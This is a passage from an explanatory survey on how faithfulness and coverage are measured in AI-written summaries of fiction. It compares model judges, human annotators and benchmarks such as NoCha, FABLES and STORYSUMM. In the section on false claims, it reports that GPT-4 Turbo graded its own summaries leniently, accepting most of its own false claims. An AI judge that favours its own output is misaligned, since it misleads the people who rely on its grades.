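| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, 50 passages | 49.7% | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o, 5 passages | 28.2% | 33.7% | 90.0% |

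All five open models scored below 25%. The models did not all attempt the same pairs, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused to answer about half the time. On the 354 pairs that all six proprietary models attempted, GPT-4o still scored highest, at 58.2%.

GPT-4o failed on 273 of its 617 pairs of contradictory claims. Its scores for single claims imply that it gave both claims the same label in 258 of these pairs and reversed the labels in the other 15. A grader might be able to use this pattern by writing a contradictory version of each claim in a summary and distrusting the judge whenever it accepts or rejects both, though Karpinska and colleagues did not test this.

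Most claims in a summary are true, so a grader should pay close attention to how often a judge rejects true claims. Four of the six models rejected 40% to 48% of the true claims in NoCha. The rates are probably lower for summaries, because GPT-4 Turbo rejected only about 7% of the true claims in *FABLES*. But it caught 79% of the false claims in NoCha and only 41% of those in *FABLES*. The claims differed, and the model versions and prompts may have differed too. A judge's error rates on one set of claims are therefore a poor guide to its rates on another.

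### Does it help to know what to look for?

NoCha also allows a more direct test of whether the judge can tell from a claim where to look. For 121 pairs, readers recorded how much of the book is needed to decide which claim is true. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, and a longer passage for 39.7%. The remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book.

The six models got 59.8% of the sentence-level pairs right, 47.6% of the passage-level pairs and 41.6% of the whole-book pairs. This pattern supports the reply to the circularity objection, since claims were easier to check when their evidence was in one place. But there were only about 15 sentence-level pairs, and the models still failed on them four times in ten. A common test of long-context models is to find an unrelated sentence hidden in a long text. GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on the basic version but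 got only 40.2% of the NoCha pairs right.

The keyword search was useful for the easiest pairs. With 50 passages, which made up 17% of a book on average, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the sentence-level pairs right but only 41.4% of the whole-book ones. With five passages, it rejected two thirds of all true claims. GPT-4 Turbo also rejected many true claims in *FABLES* when given only short evidence.

Extra text can also worsen a model's performance. Four of the books were collections of short stories, so Karpinska and colleagues could give a model either the whole collection or only the story a claim was about. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 percentage points lower on the same claims when given the whole collection. The Gemini models were much less affected.

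Books set in invented worlds were harder too. The six models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on general knowledge when a story takes place in the real world. A judge validated on historical novels may therefore do worse on fantasy.

The models sometimes gave wrong explanations for correct labels. Three of the researchers checked explanations for seven books they had read and found errors in 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations for correct labels, 21.7% of GPT-4o's and 65.9% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped a character dispose of a body, but supported its answer with a sentence that isn't in the book. Someone who checks a judge's flags by reading only its explanations could easily be misled.

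Newer results are scarce. According to *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, NoCha grew by 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports a top score of 67.4%, by OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. That was a large improvement on GPT-4o within months. There seem to be no published NoCha scores for 2026 models, which may well do far better.

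### Training a model to check claims

CLIPPER is a method for making training data for claim checkers, and its developers ran into the circularity problem too. They wanted thousands of labeled claims about books, but human readers cost about $1.70 per claim. They tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done poorly on NoCha, write true and false claims from the full text. Only 26.9% of a sample of 52 claims were free of errors.

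Pham and colleagues got around this by shortening the books first. For each of 479 public-domain novels, which averaged about 90,000 tokens, Claude wrote a chapter-by-chapter outline of about 8,700 tokens and GPT-4o wrote a short summary. Claude then used the outlines and summaries to write pairs of claims, along with the reasoning behind each label, and GPT-4o checked the claims against the outlines. Each claim cost about 5 cents, and 83.3% of a sample of 66 claims were free of errors.

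Checking a claim against a short outline is much easier than checking it against a novel, and the researchers disagreed with GPT-4o on only one of the 72 pairs they reviewed. But a claim based on a wrong outline will be wrong too, and about 9% of the sampled claims were invalid when the researchers compared them with the books.

Pham and colleagues used the claims to train three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, giving them the full books, not the outlines. The table shows the share of pairs the models got right before and after training.

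| Model | CLIPPER's own test, before | After | NoCha, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| ProLong 8B | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

Scores on NoCha roughly doubled for two of the models but remained only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Pham and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to the type of claim. Their claims are about events important enough to appear in an outline, while readers who write claims for NoCha often use small details. Some of the improvement on CLIPPER's test may also come from learning how Claude tends to write false claims, since Claude wrote both the training and test claims.

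The higher scores may be more relevant to grading summaries than they first appear, because a summary also consists mostly of events that would appear in an outline. Still, the best model failed on about a quarter of the pairs in CLIPPER's test. The Qwen model also mostly made the mistake a grader most needs to avoid, accepting false claims. In an analysis of its errors on book-level claims, it accepted 97 false claims and rejected 37 true ones. Among the false claims it accepted, the most common error was a changed event (43.2%), followed by a changed person (31.6%), such as swapping Marta and Joren in a sentence.

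Models trained on claims about single chapters did better than models trained on claims that combined several chapters, even when the test claims combined several. Pham and colleagues suspect that models of this size are too small to learn to reason across chapters, but they did not train larger ones.

### The whole book, pieces or a digest

A model judge can read a book in parts. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) compared four ways of having a model grade a novel. They collected 600 new novels averaging 121,000 tokens and tested the judges on 150 of them. The judges rated the novels themselves, not summaries, and Yang and Jin compared these scores with readers' average ratings on the book website Goodreads.

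The table gives Kendall's tau between the judges' overall scores and the readers' ratings.

| How the judge takes in the novel | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book in one prompt | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| One chapter at a time, scores averaged | 0.152 | 0.151 |
| One chapter at a time, revising a running evaluation | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Digest of plot, characters and sample passages | 0.134 | 0.144 |

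All of these correlations are weak. With a tau of 0.152, a judge puts about 58% of pairs of novels in the same order as readers do, compared with 50% by chance. Readers' ratings depend heavily on taste, so the judges may have understood the plots and still ranked the novels differently. Yang and Jin also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on readers' reviews, which reached 0.277 working from digests, so training on reviews helped more here than access to the full text.

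Reading the whole book gave the worst results, although it had given the best ones in *FABLES*. Yang and Jin tested it only on novels that fit into 128,000 tokens, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in tasks is a likely reason for the opposite results. Kim and colleagues asked about one claim at a time, while Yang and Jin asked for ratings of a whole novel, and the single-prompt judges often wrote generic reviews that could fit many books. This gives some support for checking claims separately instead of asking a judge to read a novel and rate a summary of it from 1 to 5.

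Inconsistencies build up over many revisions in the running evaluation, as they do with incremental updating in summarization. Averaging chapter scores avoids this, and the judge still reads the whole book. But for faithfulness, averaging would have the same problem as retrieval with claims that depend on two distant chapters. Yang and Jin gave the judge each chapter with a summary of the earlier ones, which may help.

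A digest is the cheapest option because the judge can reuse it for every evaluation. Digests written by the much cheaper GPT-4o mini worked about as well as GPT-4o's. But a digest is also a model-written summary, so using one to check another summary brings back the circularity. If the digest repeats the notary's story that Marta sold the farm, the judge will approve the same mistake in the summary and reject a summary that correctly blames Joren. A digest also leaves out most small events, so the judge can't check claims about them.

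### Judges from 2026

Recent judges handle long texts better, at least up to a point. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested several on LongRewardBench, where a judge reads a long text and chooses the better of two responses to a task based on it, so guessing would score 50%. The table covers the 216 items that every listed judge could process. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before answering, while Kev-4B is a small "decision model" that returns probabilities without writing text.

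| Length of text in tokens | Items | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Kev-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 59 | 84.7% | 79.7% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| 8,000 | 59 | 84.7% | 71.2% | 76.3% | 59.3% |
| 16,000 | 48 | 77.1% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 56.2% |
| 32,000 | 41 | 80.5% | 73.2% | 58.5% | 56.1% |
| 64,000 | 9 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.6% | 44.4% |

GPT-5.6's accuracy fell only slightly with length, while Kev-4B lost almost 20 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The last row is very uncertain because it has only nine items, so each one changes accuracy by 11 points. Even 64,000 tokens is only about half a typical novel. Choosing the better of two responses also differs from deciding whether a claim is true, because a judge can often choose correctly without finding every error in either response.

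GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 chose the wrong response for 15% to 20% of even the shortest texts, so length isn't the only problem. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* describes a similar problem with summaries of short news articles. Two smaller open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed only moderately with experts when rating factual consistency, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 and 0.53. For Qwen, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.69. Some of Qwen's errors therefore came from failing to use information already present in its internal activity when producing a score, and a better understanding of the text would not necessarily fix them.

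Evidence on full-length novels is mixed. In the tests by Du and colleagues, most models still struggled with the length of novels, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. *Too Long, Didn't Model*, by Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, tested whether seven leading models could report a novel's plot, the makeup of its fictional world and how much time passes in the story. None could do so reliably beyond 64,000 tokens. The study appeared in March 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest models available by the end of that year.

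Better models have weakened the circularity objection. A judge needs to catch most of a summarizer's errors, and its own error rates have to be known, but it doesn't need to understand a novel perfectly. Researchers can measure those rates against human labels without relying on any model, and the 723 labeled claims from *FABLES* would be an obvious place to start with a current judge. No one seems to have published such a rerun, so the best published F1 on those claims remains the 0.582 from 2024.

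The objection is still strong when the summarizer is the best model available. A newer model can grade an older, weaker one, but the best model's only possible judges are itself and models of similar ability, which may misread the same passages. Its summaries will also contain the fewest errors, so even a judge with a low false-alarm rate could raise more false alarms than it finds real errors.

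## Errors that readers and automatic metrics missed

When researchers test automatic graders against human labels, a grader that catches an error the labelers missed loses points for it. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested how many errors people miss. Melanie Subbiah had also led *Reading Subtext*, in which writers graded summaries of their own stories. For *STORYSUMM*, the researchers chose stories short enough for several groups to read in full.

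The study used 32 stories by amateur writers on Reddit, averaging 767 words. Few people had read the stories, so models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them in training. Three models from 2022 and 2023 (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2) each summarized 11 of the stories, and three newer ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) summarized the other 21, giving 96 summaries of about 140 words. Graders ignored commentary, such as a closing remark about the bonds of friendship, when judging whether a summary was faithful.

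The share of summaries that passed depended heavily on who graded them. Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and four freelancers from Upwork judged whole summaries. A summary passed with either group if at least three of its four members approved it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork freelancers 64%, and the researchers 45%. These figures appear to cover only the 33 summaries by the older models. Subbiah and colleagues used Upwork for the rest of the study and warned against using Mechanical Turk for this task.

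### Three searches for errors

Three groups then looked for errors in all 96 summaries:

- *Annotators.* Three Upwork freelancers who had passed a short test judged each summary sentence by sentence and explained every rejection. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- *Experts.* Three of the researchers labeled whole summaries, then discussed every disagreement until they settled on one label. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the labels.
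- *Hybrid.* GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three other freelancers read the list, responded to each suggestion and labeled the whole summary. The prompt required GPT-4 to name a possible error even if the summary had none.

Subbiah and colleagues merged the results. They counted a summary as unfaithful if the annotators or the experts had failed it. They also reviewed the errors that the hybrid group had reported and discarded the mistaken ones. The annotators alone had passed 63.5% of the summaries, but after the merger only 37.5% (36 of 96) counted as faithful.

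The table shows what each group contributed. The counts follow from the published percentages. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Group | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Found by no other group | Faithful summaries failed (of 36) | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 35 | 2 | 0 by definition | 0.85 |
| Experts | 43 | 4 | 0 by definition | 0.27 |
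| Hybrid | 50 | 6 | 15 | 0.23 |

The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, but still missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. Most researchers would have accepted labels with that much agreement as correct. The experts missed 17 even after discussing their labels, although each story takes only about three minutes to read. Twelve of the 60 were found in only one of the three searches, so a fourth search would probably find more.

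The proportions don't carry over to books. A summary in this study has about six sentences, while a book summary in *FABLES* has about 24 claims, so it has more chances to contain an error. Someone grading a novel's summary can't reread the source in three minutes, which suggests that readers miss more errors. But a novel repeats its main facts over hundreds of pages, and the readers in *FABLES* spent five to six minutes on each claim. The stories are also too short to test how well people connect passages 200 pages apart. One of the two Reddit forums is for short scary stories, which may have more twist endings than most novels.

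Most claims in the book summaries of *FABLES* have a label from only one reader. The results from *STORYSUMM* suggest that a second or third reader would have found more errors, but nobody knows how many.

It is also uncertain whether errors get harder to find as models improve. Subbiah and colleagues report such a trend in the annotators' labels. All three annotators had marked the same sentence in 9 of the 15 older-model summaries they judged unfaithful, but in only 5 of the 20 newer-model ones. The trend is weaker in the merged labels, with all three groups finding errors in 10 of the 25 unfaithful summaries by older models and 10 of the 35 by newer ones. The newer models also summarized different and longer stories, which could explain some of the difference.

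### How metrics scored against both sets of labels

Subbiah and colleagues tested several automatic graders against the annotators' labels and then against the merged labels. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mixtral whether a whole summary was consistent with its story, and had them answer yes or no, either directly or after a few sentences of reasoning. They also tried the claim-by-claim method from *FABLES*, with GPT-4 as the judge, and passed a summary only if all of its claims passed.

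| Grader | Summaries called faithful | Balanced accuracy, annotators' labels | Balanced accuracy, merged labels | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, reasoning first | 97% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 3 |
| Claude 3, yes or no | 95% | 57.1% | 54.2% | 5 |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 94% | 56.3% | 52.8% | 5 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 71% | 63.0% | 57.8% | 21 |
| GPT-4, claim by claim | 53% | 67.1% | 65.3% | 35 |
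| MiniCheck | 18% | 45.9% | 46.9% | 48 |
| Human experts | 55% | 68.7% | 85.8% | 43 |

Different graders rated anywhere from 18% to 97% of the same summaries as faithful. Asking GPT-4 to reason first made it much more lenient, and it found 5 unfaithful summaries instead of 21. MiniCheck found 48, but only because it rejected most summaries, whether they were faithful (86% rejected) or unfaithful (80%).

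Claim-by-claim checking had the best balanced accuracy of the automatic methods that Subbiah and colleagues ran on all 96 summaries. UniEval reached 69.2% on the older models' summaries, which they had used to choose its pass mark, but only 54.3% on the newer models' summaries. A pass mark chosen on one generation of models may therefore be useless for the next.

With the annotators' labels as the standard, GPT-4's claim-by-claim method (67.1%) looked almost as good as the experts (68.7%). The reason is that the experts had failed 19 summaries that the annotators had passed, and each of these counted as a mistake by the experts. Their balanced accuracy changes with the labels (faithful summaries first, then unfaithful ones):

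experts, annotators' labels: (42/61 + 24/35) / 2 = 68.7%

experts, merged labels: (36/36 + 43/60) / 2 = 85.8%

The experts' answers are the same in both lines. Their score rises partly because the merged labels include every error they found, so none of their reports can count as a false alarm. Their true lead over GPT-4 is probably smaller than the 20 points in the table. But someone who saw only the annotators' labels could have concluded that GPT-4 graded these summaries about as well as experts.

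### Implied meanings

In one story, the narrator visits the grave of a mother they remember as sweet and witty. When they speak to her, her voice answers with insults. The narrator laughs and replies, "At least you won't hurt me or Hector anymore." The reader has to infer that the mother was cruel and that the narrator is relieved.

All three models that summarized the story missed this. Davinci-3 wrote that the mother still has plenty of wit and humor, ChatGPT wrote that her voice comforts the narrator, and Claude 2 wrote that the narrator finds comfort in talking to her spirit.

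Subbiah and colleagues don't report which graders, if any, passed these summaries. But metrics that look up passages could miss the error, because the sentence calling the mother sweet directly supports the wrong reading. Using one model to check another is also risky, since models from two companies made the same mistake.

Another story is about a stray terrier. A woman tells him, "I'll see you tomorrow", and he concludes that Tomorrow is his name. The summary describes him as "a small terrier named Tomorrow". The story states that the dog knew his name was Tomorrow, so a grader who searched for the word would find support. A grader would have to notice that the story is told from the dog's point of view to recognize the error, and only one of the three groups objected to it.

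### Later reversals

The narrator of a Valentine's Day story asks a woman to be his valentine, daydreams about her and cooks pasta. He keeps repeating that her heart is his. When she arrives, she is puzzled to see only one plate. He stabs her, careful not to damage her heart, then eats it, as he has done with a different woman every year.

Claude 2's summary begins with the claim that the protagonist "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day" and adds that he prepares a romantic dinner for the woman. The annotators checked every sentence but missed the error. The story's opening fits the summary's first sentence, and the opening takes on a different meaning only after the murder. A grader who checks a sentence only against the part of the story where it seems to belong can easily miss later events that show the sentence is wrong.

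The error is less serious than it sounds. The same summary goes on to describe the murder and the meal and explains that the man sees them as an expression of love, so a reader who finishes it would not mistake the story for a romance. ChatGPT's summary makes a smaller version of the mistake by saying that the man prepares a meal for the woman, when the single plate was always for himself.

### Mixed-up people and small details

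In another story, a woman approaches a man who tells her that he is devoted to his husband. The husband then says, "Get lost, Karen." The summary merges the two men into one gay man who turns her down and calls her a Karen. The annotators and the experts all missed this error, and only the hybrid group found it.

A similar mistake appears in a summary of a story about AirTags, which are small tracking devices. In the story, Margot gathers them up and Jane, the narrator, throws them out of a car window. In the summary, Jane forces Margot to throw them. A grader who remembers the two women, the devices and the window may not check who threw them.

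Books have more characters for a model to confuse. Chang and colleagues found that Claude 2's summary of *A History of Burning* wrongly named Rajni as the mother of another character, Hari. BooookScore couldn't detect this error because its judge isn't given the book. GPT-4's summary described Hari's parents correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. A coherence judge could in principle detect that contradiction, but not determine which version was true.

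Other errors are easy to miss because they hardly matter. One summary said that a rescue team was about to leave when its radio started working again, while in the story the team members only look at each other. Another switched between "he" and "she" for a male narrator. Subbiah and colleagues found that the errors all three groups caught tended to concern central events, while those that at least one group missed often involved small details or subtle changes of meaning.

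A single small error was enough for a summary to count as unfaithful, so the merged labels don't mean that 62.5% of the summaries would seriously mislead a reader.

### False claims that two judges accepted

In *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues had model judges check 69 false claims against the full text of the books. Claude 3 Opus accepted 28 of them as true, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 24 of those 28. If the two judges' mistakes had been unrelated, GPT-4 Turbo would have accepted about 17 of the 28. A second opinion from GPT-4 Turbo would have exposed only four of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes.

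About 75% of the false claims that Claude 3 Opus accepted required indirect reasoning, meaning that no single passage refutes them. Among all false claims about these seven books, the share was 62.8%. The difference is only three or four claims, so it is weak evidence that judges find indirect reasoning especially hard.

The evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was lenient toward its own summaries is stronger. It accepted 121 of the 124 claims from them, including 14 of the 17 false ones. It accepted 27 of the 52 false claims from other models' summaries and rejected 48 of their true claims. Claude 3 Opus caught 9 of GPT-4 Turbo's 17 false claims, so at least some of them were detectable. GPT-4 Turbo may have misread the same passages twice or favored its own wording.

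Some errors come from pages that aren't part of the story. Kim and colleagues left acknowledgments and author biographies in the books, and this material affected 19% to 35% of the summaries from each model except Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo turned a brief mention of one author's social media accounts into four characters, including an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator. The reader pointed out that the novel isn't set in the modern world. A judge that receives the same pages could take them as support for such a claim, so removing them first may help.

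### Mistakes and interpretations

Some errors in the merged labels are debatable. In one Reddit story, a beam of light pulls a man into the night sky, and the summary calls it an alien abduction. Many readers would agree, but the story never calls its strange figures aliens.

*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) returned to the *STORYSUMM* summaries to study such cases. Two of the researchers relabeled all 568 sentences as objective or subjective, counting a sentence as subjective if its wording left room for different readings. Most of the unfaithful sentences were also subjective. This overlap is partly due to the method, because the researchers developed their categories by reading the earlier annotators' disagreements.

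They also checked whether people write sentences whose faithfulness annotators dispute. Three graduate students wrote 15 summaries, and three annotators judged every claim in them. All three annotators gave the same label to 76% of these claims and to 73% of the claims in model-written summaries of the same stories. The difference was not statistically significant. Summarizing fiction therefore seems to lead to disputes over faithfulness whether a person or a model writes the summary.

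In another test, a model rewrote sentences to introduce or remove ambiguity. All three annotators agreed on 56% of the sentences meant to be unambiguous and 27% of those meant to be ambiguous. The researchers attributed the disagreement on the supposedly unambiguous sentences largely to annotator error.

They propose having a model correct a sentence instead of labeling it true or false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either repeated each sentence or rewrote it to stay closer to the story, for example by replacing "aliens" with a description of the figures. A changed sentence counts as flagged, and the amount of change indicates how far the original was from a statement that everyone could accept. These rewrites raised agreement among annotators by 21 percentage points. An editor could use the corrected sentence directly, but the method is less useful as a score because it groups clear mistakes with arguable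 interpretations, since both lead to a rewrite.

### When a model looks for errors first

The hybrid group found the most errors in *STORYSUMM*, so it may help to have a model propose errors for people to confirm. But the kind of help matters. Subbiah and colleagues tried four approaches on the 33 summaries by older models. Under the merged labels, 25 of these summaries are unfaithful and 8 are faithful.

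| Help for the Upwork freelancers | Unfaithful summaries found (of 25) | Faithful summaries failed (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 |
| A critique of the summary by Claude | 9 | 3 |
| One possible error from GPT-4, with arguments for and against | 16 | 3 |
| A list of possible errors from GPT-4 (hybrid) | 21 | 1 |

The comparison favors the hybrid method because the errors it found were added to the merged labels, while those found through the critiques and the arguments were not. Still, freelancers who read Claude's critiques did worse than those who had no help. A published example suggests why. One summary said that a man named Daniel agrees to go to rehab when he first wakes up in the hospital, but in the story he agrees only after waking up a second time. Claude's critique mentioned this error but called it minor and concluded that the summary was consistent overall, so a freelancer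 who trusted that conclusion would have marked the summary as consistent.

Giving readers a list of possible errors can also lead them to mark correct statements as wrong. In a story about a family curse, the narrator, Hope, says that a woman named Margaret cursed her to this life. The summary correctly calls Hope a victim of the curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was an error, and the freelancers agreed because the curse had technically been aimed at Hope's father. The researchers later discarded the objection.

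Such false alarms were much more common with newer models. The hybrid group failed 14 of the 28 faithful summaries by the newer models, compared with 1 of 8 by the older ones. If GPT-4 has to name an error in every summary, people will have to reject more bad suggestions as summaries improve. The researchers' final review is therefore essential, and it takes time from people who know the stories well.

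In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each summary in two existing datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model quoted the first unsupported passage it found and gave a reason. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 of the QAGS-C cases and 100 of the SummEval cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree.

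In 44 of these cases, both models had flagged a summary that the original label called consistent. The reviewers sided with the models in 43 of them, including all 34 from SummEval, where a summary counts as consistent only if three experts all gave it the top rating. As with the annotators in *STORYSUMM*, unanimous agreement had not ruled out errors. When both models approved a summary that the label called inconsistent, the reviewers sided with the models less often, in 27 of 40 cases.

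Correcting the labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on QAGS-C and Gemini's by 8.5. On SummEval, the gains were 2.3 and 3.8 points, but these figures are partly estimated because the researchers did not review every case.

These gains may be overstated, since the reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding. The freelancers' response to GPT-4's suggestion about Hope shows that wrong reasons can be persuasive. If the two reviewers couldn't agree, a majority vote decided the label, and the two models had two of the five votes. The articles also average under 400 words, so the reviewers could easily check a flagged passage against the whole source. With a novel, they would have to rely much more on the model's explanation.

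The reviewers also never looked at summaries on which both models agreed with the original label, which made up more than 80% of each dataset. Atasoy and colleagues treated those labels as correct, so any error that the annotators and both models had missed would have stayed in the data. To estimate how many such errors remain, someone would have to check a random sample of those summaries.

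## Measuring what a summary leaves out

A summary of the novel about Marta might read, "Marta grows up on her family's farm. Later she takes the ferry to the mainland." Both sentences are true, so a method that checks claims scores it 100% faithful, even though it leaves out the forged deed and the murder trial. A summary that explained them would contain more claims that could be wrong, and might well score lower.

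Graders therefore need a separate score for coverage:

coverage = key facts in the summary / all key facts in the source

If a reader lists 20 key facts and the two-sentence summary contains one of them, its coverage is 5%. Writing the list is the difficult part. A grader can check a false claim in the summary against the source, but to find an omission, the grader has to start from the book and decide which of its many events belong in 600 words.

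Omissions can also be more common than invented statements. In a study that *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites, clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts and flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented statements.

Model judges do badly when a prompt simply asks them whether anything important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by removing, adding or changing a fact in complete notes of medical consultations. Eight versions of a model judge then scored the notes against the consultation transcripts. When a fact had been added or changed, the judges scored the flawed note below the complete one 79% to 94% of the time, counting a tie as half. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Asking judges to rate coverage can be just as unhelpful, as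 it was for government reports in *LLM-ReSum*.

Fox and colleagues detected omissions better with a prompt that made the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The best of the original judges that gave scores caught 8.3% at a similar false-alarm rate. The model also had more room to reason with the new prompt. That seems to have been essential, because without it the same prompt ranked the pairs of notes little better than chance.

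### What readers found missing

The readers in *FABLES* knew the books, so they could notice what was missing without a list. Kim and colleagues sorted the readers' general comments on the summaries by the problems they mentioned. The table shows the share of each model's summaries that received each type of comment.

| Model | Omits something important | Overemphasizes something | Underemphasizes something | Praised as comprehensive |
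|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.0% | 20.8% | 12.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.4% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% |
| Mixtral | 65.4% | 46.2% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8% | 34.6% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.6% | 30.8% | 38.5% | 15.4% |

The models ranked differently on faithfulness and coverage. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, but readers complained about omissions in 21 of GPT-4 Turbo's 26 summaries and 17 of GPT-4's. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims and tied with GPT-4 on omissions. Length may explain part of this, since Mixtral and GPT-4 made the most claims per summary (about 27 and 26, compared with 22 for GPT-4 Turbo).

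Kim and colleagues divided the omissions into five kinds. The examples here are from the novel about Marta:

- *Characters.* The summary never mentions her brother. Readers missed a crucial character in 23.1% of the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and by Mixtral.
- *Events.* It leaves out the murder trial. This was a common complaint, affecting 33.3% to 65.4% of summaries, depending on the model.
- *Details.* It mentions the deed but not the forged signature. Between 16.7% and 38.5% of summaries lacked a significant detail about a character, event or object.
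- *Relationships.* It doesn't say that Joren is Marta's uncle.
- *Themes.* It recounts the plot but misses that the novel is about betrayal within a family.

These percentages are probably too low because readers did not list every omission. A reader who wrote mainly about false claims, for example, may not have mentioned a missing character. Because the lists were incomplete, Kim and colleagues recorded only whether a summary had each kind of omission. The percentages also depend on readers' taste, since a 440-word summary omits nearly everything in a novel and usually only one reader per book decided which omissions mattered.

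Readers also noticed that some summaries emphasized the end of the book at the expense of the beginning. This affected at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's, two models that often received the whole book at once. These percentages represent only about five summaries for Claude and two for GPT-4 Turbo, but a larger study of newer models found the same tendency.

### Which chapters summaries cover

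In *Attention Flows*, Hicke and colleagues matched sentences from Wikipedia and model-written summaries of 150 novels to the chapters they describe. A chapter counts as skipped if no sentence matches it. They also averaged the positions of the matches, on a scale from 0 at the start of a book to 1 at the end.

| Writer | Sentences per summary | Chapters skipped | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
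| Wikipedia editors | 38.5 | 22% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 17% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 24% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.4 | 29% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.7 | 35% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.4 | 36% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 18.5 | 38% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.0 | 43% | 0.55 |
| GLM 4 9B | 12.8 | 44% | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 18.9 | 45% | 0.54 |

GPT-5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the Wikipedia editors, but it didn't necessarily cover the novels better. Its summaries were longer, and each of its sentences matched 2.7 chapters on average, compared with 2.0 for the editors. A sentence that matches three chapters may say very little about any of them. Llama 4 Scout wrote the longest summaries and still skipped 35% of the chapters, so length alone doesn't ensure coverage.

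The figures in the table average over prompts with and without the novel's text. Giving the models the text reduced the share of chapters they skipped from 42% to 27%, but it also moved the average position of their focus further toward the end, from 0.53 to 0.56–0.57. In a novel of 32 chapters, the average in this collection, 0.03 is about one chapter. The models' focus on the end is clearer in Hicke and colleagues' plots of the matches along the length of the novels, where the editors' focus was fairly even, while most models' focus, including GPT-5.4's, rose sharply in the last part.

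They also looked for a cause inside one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by measuring how strongly it drew on each chapter while writing each sentence. In *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, at least 86% of sentences described the chapter the model drew on most. In *Rookwood*, which has 51, only 25% to 33% did. Small models may therefore lose track of the right chapter in longer books, although four novels and one model are too few to establish this.

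### A tree of key facts

Counting chapters shows where a summary's attention goes, but not whether it includes the right facts. HAMLET, by Deng and colleagues, uses lists of facts written by a model, GPT-4o. It covers 16 novels that average 101,000 tokens, most of them published after January 2025. The method has six steps:

1. Software cuts each novel into pieces of 4,000 tokens.
2. GPT-4o arranges the key facts of each piece in a tree. The root is the central theme, the branches are supporting ideas or parts of the plot, and the leaves are specific details. Each piece gets one tree about events and another about their deeper meaning.
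3. GPT-4o checks whether the text supports each fact, whether the fact is objective and whether it is significant. The software deletes any fact that fails a check, along with everything below it in the tree.
4. GPT-4o writes a question for each tree.
5. The model under test receives the whole novel and answers each question with a short summary.
6. GPT-4o checks which key facts from the tree appear in the answer.

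Each level has its own score:

recall at a level = key facts at that level found in the answer / all key facts at that level

Suppose a tree of facts has one root, four branches and eight leaves. An answer that contains the root, two branches and one leaf scores 100%, 50% and 12.5% on the three levels. A single score for all 13 facts would be 31%, which would not show that the answer has the general idea but few details.

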